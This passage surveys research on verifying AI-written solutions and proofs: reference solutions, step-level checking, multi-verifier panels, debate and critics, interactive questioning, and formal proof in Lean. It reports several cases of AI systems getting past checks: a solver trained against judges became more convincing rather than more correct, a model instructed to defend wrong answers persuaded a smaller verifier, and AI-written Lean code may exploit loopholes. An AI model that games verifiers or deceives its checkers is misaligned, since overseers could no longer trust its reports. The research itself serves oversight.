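Responses were 22% to 46% longer on average, so some of the improvement may come from the extra working. On the science questions, a random option is right about a quarter of the time and could act as a hint. With Gemini 3 Pro, checking a guess first cut errors on these questions by about 30% and raised accuracy to 94.9%. The set has only 198 questions, so the improvement amounts to about four more correct answers.

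Checking a guess first sometimes spoils the solution. In one problem about renovating and selling a house, a model correctly rejected the guess but then misread an increase of 150% as an increase *to* 150%. Wu and Yao found that checking first spoiled solutions more often in smaller models, which may have less capacity for the extra task.

These gains contrast with contextual drag, the loss of accuracy after reading a full wrong draft. The difference might arise because the drafts contained reasoning and the guesses did not. Wu and Yao partly tested this by having models attempt each task twice and comparing two versions of the second attempt. In one, the model saw its earlier answer and reasoning and tried to improve them. In the other, it saw only the answer, checked it and solved the problem again from scratch. The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B on two sets of programming problems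 and two sets of tasks that required writing a request to other software.

| | Programming, set 1 | Programming, set 2 | Software requests, set 1 | Software requests, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 81.1% | 56.8% | 55.1% | 38.6% |
| Second attempt, with earlier answer and reasoning | 85.9% | 56.2% | 63.9% | 55.6% |
| Second attempt, with earlier answer only | 90.2% | 61.5% | 64.0% | 57.1% |

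Leaving out the reasoning improved the programming results by about 4 to 5 points. It made little difference to the software requests, where the reasoning was already short. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Wu and Yao repeated the process several times. Accuracy fell sharply when the model carried forward all its earlier reasoning, but not when it carried forward only its last answer.

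These results fit the idea that seeing the earlier reasoning makes the model a worse checker. But the instructions also differed, since only the answer-only version told the model to start from scratch. A fair test would keep the instructions the same and vary only whether the model sees the reasoning.

The kind of answer probably matters too. An answer of 1 to an arbitrary problem would mislead few models, whereas Cheng and colleagues' drafts were real attempts with plausible mistakes. A plausible answer can mislead a verifier even with little or no reasoning, as it did the judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Like the results on contextual drag, Wu and Yao's figures are for new solutions rather than verdicts, so they don't provide a catch rate.

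### Supplying a reference solution

An AI verifier can check a solution against one known to be correct, as teachers often mark homework with an answer key to avoid solving every problem themselves. But the solution being checked may use a different method.

*Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 grade-school problems. In one, candidate A gets 20% of 100 votes, B gets 50% more than A, and C gets the rest. The usual solution counts 20 votes for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. An alternative uses fractions. A and B together have 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of the votes, so C has the other half.

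The researchers prepared a usual and an alternative solution to each problem, then made four faulty copies of each solution by planting different kinds of error. This gave 2,000 solutions, of which 400 were correct. A model had to identify the faulty step and the kind of error, or recognize that the solution had no error. The table shows how often two models succeeded.

| What the model had for comparison | GPT-4o, usual solutions | GPT-4o, alternative solutions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, usual solutions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, alternative solutions |
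|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% | 43.4% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| The usual solution | 75.5% | 53.3% | 85.3% | 67.7% |
| A correct solution by the same method | 75.5% | 73.8% | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| A reference the model wrote itself | 67.1% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 72.2% |

Even without a reference, the models did worse on alternative solutions than on the usual ones. When they had the usual solution for comparison, GPT-4o's gap grew from 9.5 to 22.2 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. This suggests that a reference introduces its own framing. A verifier whose reference uses "20 votes" may treat "0.2" as a mistake, or follow the reference so closely that it never examines the other method.

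The mismatched reference still raised GPT-4o's score on alternative solutions by about 10 points, and scores rose for nine of the ten models in the main comparison. These scores combine correct and faulty solutions, so we can't tell whether the mismatched reference made models reject more valid alternatives or just helped them less with the faulty ones. A teacher who wants to avoid penalizing unusual methods would need to know how often models reject valid solutions.

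The scores with a matching reference are probably higher than a checker would achieve in practice, where nobody has a correct version of every student's solution. The researchers made each faulty solution by altering a correct one, then supplied the correct one as the reference. The model therefore had to find the difference between two nearly identical texts, much like the proofreaders who had read a correct copy beforehand.

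Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own reference in four stages:

1. It separates the facts in the problem from the question.
2. It turns each step of the student's solution into a question, such as "How many votes did candidate A get?", and adds the original question at the end.
3. It answers these questions from the facts, without seeing the student's calculations.
4. It compares its answers with the student's solution and gives a verdict.

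In this protocol, the model solves the problem first but follows the student's method. It sees the student's choice of steps but not the student's numbers, so it should catch a miscalculated step more easily than a missing one. Adding the original question at the end gives some protection against missing steps, because the model still has to answer the actual problem.

The method requires several model calls per solution instead of one, and a simpler change sometimes worked almost as well. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, it scored 63.4% on the usual solutions and 59.3% on the alternatives. Gemini benefited much less from this instruction, scoring 65.6% and 58.1%, so its gain from writing a reference can't come only from reasoning at greater length.

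Writing its own reference raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, only from 20.2% to 23.5% on the usual solutions. Even the nearly identical correct solution raised it only to 34.6%, so besides struggling to solve the problems, the model also had trouble comparing two solutions and classifying the error.

### References that hide the error

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) also compared ordinary reference solutions with ones that follow the student's method. They asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 solutions to harder problems.

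One problem asks how many kitchens there are on a space station with 72 rooms in three identical cylinders. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens. The reference solution divides 72 by 3 to get 24 rooms per cylinder, subtracts the 19 bedrooms and bathrooms to get 5 kitchens, and multiplies by 3 to get 15 for the station. The student sets up an equation, 57 + 3x = 72, and correctly finds that x, the number of kitchens per cylinder, is 5, but then gives 5 as the total for the station. The reference has no equation, so it is hard to match with the student's steps. The researchers therefore had each model use the reference to write a corrected version of the student's solution, then compare it with the original.

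| Share of first errors located | No reference | Ordinary reference | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school problems | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, harder problems | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B, grade-school problems | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama3-70B, harder problems | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, grade-school problems | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
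| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, harder problems | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Most models did best with the corrected solution, but Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which was specially trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse with it on the grade-school problems than with no reference. In one of these problems, James is 30 and Matt will be twice James's age in five years. The student wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, which makes Matt half James's age. The model tried to correct this to x + 5 = 35/2, which is the same equation in another form. It then added contradictory steps to reach 65, the correct answer it had seen in the reference. The model solved the problem correctly when given only the problem.

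Solving the problem first gives a verifier a reason to look for an error, but it can still patch the end of a solution without finding where it went wrong. The model here could evidently solve the problem, and across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to locating the error.

Models also tended to place an error too late when the student had misunderstood the question. We would expect this if they relied on the student's reading of the problem and flagged an error only when a later step looked odd. Calculation mistakes did not show this pattern. But misreadings may simply be harder for models to locate, and the study has no condition that separates the two explanations.

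Every solution in this study was wrong, and the task was to say where. The results therefore provide no false-rejection rate and probably overstate how many errors the models would find if most solutions were correct.

### Hiding the solver's working notes

Many AI models write a long chain of thought before their final solution. A checker can read the solution without the chain of thought, which usually contains abandoned attempts and the solver's reasons for trusting each step. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this approach in Aletheia, Google DeepMind's proof-writing system. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves the solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

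They report that separating the final solution from the notes and writing the instructions carefully helped the model recognize flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may have encouraged the model to guess or bluff when solving, or that the notes may make a wrong solution seem more likely to be right. The second explanation would be a form of inherited framing, with the model misled by its own reasoning.

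Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, higher than the Deep Think model it was built on scored with any amount of computation tested. It returned solutions to 29 of them, which averaged 96%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of its answers were correct.

These results show that the whole system works well, but not how much hiding the notes contributes, because Aletheia also revises its solutions and can decline to answer, which Deep Think did not do in the same way. Aletheia gave no solution to more than 40% of the doctoral exercises, and its checker may have rejected some correct attempts. *QED* also separates the proof writer from the verifier to prevent circular reasoning, but combines this with several other safeguards.

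Hiding the notes adds almost no work, because the verifier then has less to read. But it removes only part of the solver's influence, since the finished proof still follows the solver's order and emphasis. Researchers could isolate the effect by having the same verifier judge the same proofs with and without the notes. The notes may sometimes help the verifier, for example by revealing that the solver never managed to prove a step described as routine in the final version.

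### Combining different verifiers

All the methods above change what one verifier sees. Another option is to use several verifiers and hope they miss different errors. Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 judgments about AI-written research reports and records of AI agents doing programming work in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). In each judgment, a model decided whether the work met a specific requirement, such as including a certain fact or following a project rule.

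Three of the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different errors. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for programming. If overlap has its usual definition, the number of errors both models made divided by the number at least one of them made, then two equally accurate models with these overlaps would share roughly 28% of their errors for research reports and 34% for programming.

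This is still more overlap than the roughly 4% on reports and 7% on programming that we would expect from equally accurate models with unrelated errors. Some items were evidently hard for all the models, or the models share weaknesses.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20 of 100 wrong solutions and reject 10 of 100 correct ones, and they share 6 false acceptances and 3 false rejections. For each kind of error, the shared errors are then about 18% of those made by either verifier. If a solution passes only when both verifiers accept it, false acceptances fall from 20 to 6 compared with using one verifier, but false rejections rise from 10 to 17. Checking also takes about twice as much work.

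The actual gain could be smaller, because the models differed partly in how strict they were. On programming work, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A false rejection and a false acceptance can never be the same error, so the errors of a strict model and a lenient one will overlap little even if the lenient one catches nothing that the strict one misses. To predict a panel's catch rate, we would need the overlap among false acceptances alone.

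Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes by the same model, but not a mixed panel. Accuracy improved for the first three to five votes and then leveled off. Voting corrects verdicts that vary by chance, but not an error that the model makes every time.

A panel may also lose some of its advantage when a solver trains against one of its members. This happened to the three judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, although they were much smaller models than the ones Peng and colleagues compared. Developers who want an independent check on a trained solver should therefore use at least one verifier that played no part in the training, and measure what share of the trained solver's errors it catches.

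## Trials of protocols that change how the solution is examined

Many proofs can't be checked without reading them, so the solution can't be hidden from the verifier. The verifier can still avoid following the solver's order and emphasis, for example by working through one step at a time, looking for specific errors or listening to a critic. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language, where wording has no effect. Most trials of these approaches compare complete methods, so they are better evidence about which methods catch more errors than about why.

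### Checking every step separately

Sun's step-level method makes an AI verifier fill in the missing details of a proof, on the theory that a step nobody can fill in may contain an error. The verifier works as follows:

1. It divides the proof into steps that each make one claim. Every mathematical sentence must appear in some step, so a claim that begins with "clearly" gets the same treatment as any other.
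2. It writes out a fuller argument for each step, keeping the same claim and the same route, and starts with the most critical step.
3. It lists everything the argument uses. Any outside theorem needs a proof or an exact source, and a reason why it applies.
4. It marks the step "verified" if everything has support, "flawed" if it can name a false statement or an invalid inference, and "open" otherwise.
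5. It re-examines any supposed flaw, and reopens the step if the objection turns out to be wrong.

The verifier accepts a proof only if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof once it confirms a flaw, or after five further rounds without progress.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs from the first round of First Proof. All four verifiers in the table used GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three runs. A verifier got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also located an error in the proof.

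| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| One overall judgment, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| One sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Step-level method | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

The step-level method caught every invalid proof, but it did no better overall than reading one sentence at a time. The two methods differ by a single proof in each column, so we can't tell whether the extra record-keeping helps. Changing the question is much simpler and may work as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find flaws or gaps rather than whether the proof was correct. However, Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public discussions of these problems.

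The step-level method rejected three valid proofs because they relied on unwritten conventions. One used a condition that, read literally, allows zeros on the diagonal of a matrix, although specialists assume the diagonal entries are positive.

Sun also shortened the flawed proof that relied on a false rule about the Euler characteristic, stated a missing convention, and ran the verifier on the revised proof ten times. The verifier rejected it nine times and once marked the faulty step as valid without examining it carefully.

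The nine rejections are less impressive than they seem, because the verifier's reason was partly unsound. It objected that the faulty claim contradicted an earlier statement, but the solution was a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction. For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 equals a fraction in lowest terms, then shows that the numerator and denominator are both even, which contradicts the assumption and completes the proof.

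Dividing a proof into steps can also make checking worse if the checker cannot see the rest of the proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, whereas Sun's verifier could consult the whole proof. The judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Proposing errors and testing each one

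Finding an error means searching the whole solution, whereas checking a suspected error means examining one claim. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate these two jobs in a method called OSVerify:

1. A model divides the solution into two parts, and divides each part again if it is long enough.
2. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in each part, with the full text available throughout.
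3. A validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one proposed error receives. The method rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

The method is "one-sided" because the researchers first limit the share of correct solutions it may reject, then look for the highest catch rate within that limit. This suits research problems, where correct solutions are rare and experts have little time. If a share p of solutions is correct, and the verifier accepts a share t of correct solutions and f of wrong ones, then for every correct solution that reaches the experts, they read an average of

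1 + (1 − p) × f / (p × t)

solutions. The table shows catch rates when the method may reject at most 5% of correct solutions.

| Verifier and method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify (competition-level) | First Proof (research-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
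| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, single judgment | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The zeros mark cases where a single judgment rejected more than 5% of the correct solutions. The researchers counted it as unusable in those cases, even if it caught some errors.

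If one Putnam solution in 20 is correct, then with gpt-oss-120b, experts would read about 13 solutions for each correct one after voting, 7 after OSVerify and 3 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

OSVerify also caught more errors than voting when both used the same amount of computation, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping. However, the researchers chose each threshold using the same correct solutions they reported results on. This favors both methods, and a threshold set in advance might reject more than 5% of correct solutions to new problems.

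Nie and colleagues also tried "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model discuss a solution. With gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify and the same 5% limit, debate followed by voting caught 78.8% of wrong solutions, more than ordinary voting but less than OSVerify. Using debate to propose errors and OSVerify's validator to test them caught 84.6%, almost the same as OSVerify without debate. For this model and set of problems, testing each objection separately seems to matter more than discussing it.

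The researchers then used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. This shows that the method is useful on real papers, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the method missed or how many of its objections were wrong.

None of these results shows that the solver's writing caused the single judgment to miss errors. A validator given a specific objection has a reason to doubt the solution, as does a person who has already reached a different answer, and this could help even if the errors were missed only because they were hard to find.

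### Rewriting the solution with outside information

Zhu and colleagues left each answer unchanged but rewrote the reasoning to see whether AI raters could then judge the answer more accurately. They tried three changes of style (numbered steps, more formal language and simpler language) and two methods that add information.

The first protocol, "reflect-and-rephrase", compares the solution with other attempts at the same problem. A model notes where the attempts disagree, then rewrites the reasoning to mark those places as uncertain. The second, "oracle-rephrase", extracts each factual claim and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check it. The rewritten explanation flags any claim that the stronger model found false or couldn't verify.

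The table shows the change in v_bal, the paper's score for whether reasoning helps its readers. Each figure is an average over three small solvers, and the first row also averages over the three styles. Scores before rewriting ranged from 0.63 to 0.78.

| Rewriting method | Competition math | Grade-school math | Academic subjects | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | +0.01 | −0.04 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
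| Comparison with other attempts | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fact-checking by a stronger model | not tested | not tested | +0.07 | +0.04 |

Comparing attempts helped all three solvers on both sets of mathematics problems, mostly by exposing wrong answers. The gains were small, but six improvements out of six would be unlikely by chance. The method did not help with factual questions, perhaps because a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it in every attempt. Comparing attempts would also miss a mathematical error that all the attempts share.

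Fact-checking helped with factual questions, but a user with access to a stronger model could ask that model whether the answer is right. Fact-checking may be more useful for long texts, where readers can use the flags to decide which claims to look up.

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the solvers' least confident answers to sound uncertain. This usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and rewriting every answer or none of them often worked best, because the solvers' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

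### Interactive formats

The layout of a solution may affect people more than its style affects AI raters. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students to see solutions to grade-school problems in one of four formats. The three interactive formats kept the problem and a summary of its key facts beside the solution, gave each quantity its own color and let students move through the steps with buttons. The analysis included 125 students.

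| Format | Right verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were reliably better than plain text. They didn't seem to slow students down, since the differences in time could be due to chance.

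The paper's "error detection rate", in the first column, also includes verdicts on correct solutions. Each student judged nine wrong solutions and only one correct one, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. We therefore can't tell from this study whether these formats also make people reject more correct solutions. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't locate the faulty step just by being suspicious.

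These results seem to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' earlier finding that colored highlights made people miss more errors. In that study, half of the solutions were correct, so readers had less reason to be suspicious. The interactive formats also did more than add color. Keeping the problem's key facts in view could help a reader notice a copying error, and showing one step at a time could stop the reader from skimming. Repeating the comparison with mostly correct solutions would show whether the formats still help in ordinary use.

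### Adding a critic or an opponent

A verifier can also get help from another model that looks for faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues as showing that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in AI-written code. But the critics sometimes invented problems, which could lead verifiers to reject correct solutions.

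In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text that a question was about. Part of that benefit may have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see, whereas a verifier with the full solution already has the evidence.

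Elasky and colleagues therefore tested judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model solved the problem and argued for its answer. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither model had to defend a position it thought was false. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in colored grids. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and wrong answers.

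| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

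In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Hearing only the solver's defense had made judges more willing to accept its answers, right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors on the puzzles to judges adopting the solver's framing of the problem, and most of those on the programming problems to judges taking shortcuts.

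Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed at most 6% of verdicts and had no measurable effect on accuracy. A developer could therefore use one independent critique instead of a full debate.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's claims. The two judges that did not improve also checked less when they had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, where it summarized the critique instead. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairings of critic and judge.

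*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as judges. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read an exchange and chose again. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. In consultancy, one copy argued for its assigned statement, and the participant could ask it questions.

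| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the two groups started 10 points apart. People who became unsure and guessed again would be right about half the time, which could explain much of the rise from 41%. With roughly 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, the 9-point gap in final scores could also be due to chance. The study is promising evidence for debate, but weaker than the headline comparison suggests.

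Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after it heard a single advocate, from 84.4% to 76.6%. That drop was statistically significant, and shared blind spots can't explain it because the baseline was the model's own earlier answers. Adding an opponent doesn't reliably protect a judge that can't test either side's claims.

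### Questioning the solver

A verifier without a critic can question the solver directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes rules for this that keep a persuasive answer from counting as evidence. The claim stays fixed while the verifier chooses which parts to check and asks the solver for the details it needs. Only passed checks count toward acceptance. The verifier rejects the claim if any check fails or if it runs out of rounds before enough checks have passed.

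Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the verifier does the check correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the verifier does it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes n checks is then at most

[1 − c(1 − q)]^n.

If the solver gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (a × c)^n. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail because someone makes a mistake.

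Suppose a solver says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The verifier can check this without redoing the multiplication. They pick a random list of 0s and 1s, multiply it by B and then by A, and separately multiply it by C. The two results always agree if C is right, and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. After five such checks, done without mistakes, a wrong table has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. Nothing the solver writes can change those odds, because the verifier chooses the lists at random.

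Most solutions have no test this good. If a conference schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the problem. It would take 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 once is much quicker. For a written proof, usually nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose an error, so the formula gives no guarantee.

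The paper also reports simulations in which AI verifiers questioned AI solvers on difficult multiple-choice questions. These verifiers chose what to ask and did not follow the acceptance rule above. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the solver never changed it.

| Solver and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Graduate-level science | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
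| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Graduate-level science | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. The stronger verifier accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but it still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

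In two further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these defenses (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defense convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

Haiku was more likely to accept Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%) than its deliberate ones, probably because the honest mistakes were on questions Sonnet found hard, while the deliberate ones covered every question, including easy ones. A test with deliberate mistakes can therefore make a verifier look safer than it is. The simulations also had no group where the verifier read the solution without asking questions, so they don't measure how much the questioning helped.

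### Formal proof

A formal proof removes the influence of wording. The writer expresses the theorem and every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include them. Writing "clearly" in place of a step leaves a gap that the program rejects. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that formal proofs let mathematicians build on a result without relying on the author's or journal's reputation.

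But the program checks only the statement it receives. In the solar-installation example, Lean would accept a proof that the student's lines add up to the student's total, but it would not detect that one of the lines miscopies the problem. Definitions can cause similar trouble because a familiar formula can mean something the reader doesn't expect. For example, under Lean's usual rules for whole numbers starting from zero, 3 − 5 equals 0. People therefore have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what they meant to prove. This takes much less reading than checking the whole proof, but as with any other check, people may give a plausible translation only a quick look.

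A claim that a proof was checked in Lean can also be unreliable for other reasons. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, recommends further tests when an AI model wrote the code. It notes that Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and that AI models may exploit loopholes to pass. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but by mid-November nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on that code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

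The largest formal proof so far is of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Experts accepted the original proof long ago. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote it, and it runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated it into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

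Most of the errors this work exposed were minor, but one affected an important part of the argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and use a different route in their own proof. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the flaw to a 1986 proof by Walter, in which a key claim fails for the group PSL₂(49). It reports 34 major discrepancies in the original articles.

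The flaw in Walter's proof apparently went unnoticed for 40 years, but not necessarily because his writing was persuasive. Few people could follow the mathematics, and those who could had good reason to believe the conclusion. Formal checking found the flaw but didn't show why readers had missed it. The formal proof used a repaired argument, so formally proving a theorem doesn't show that the original text was correct.
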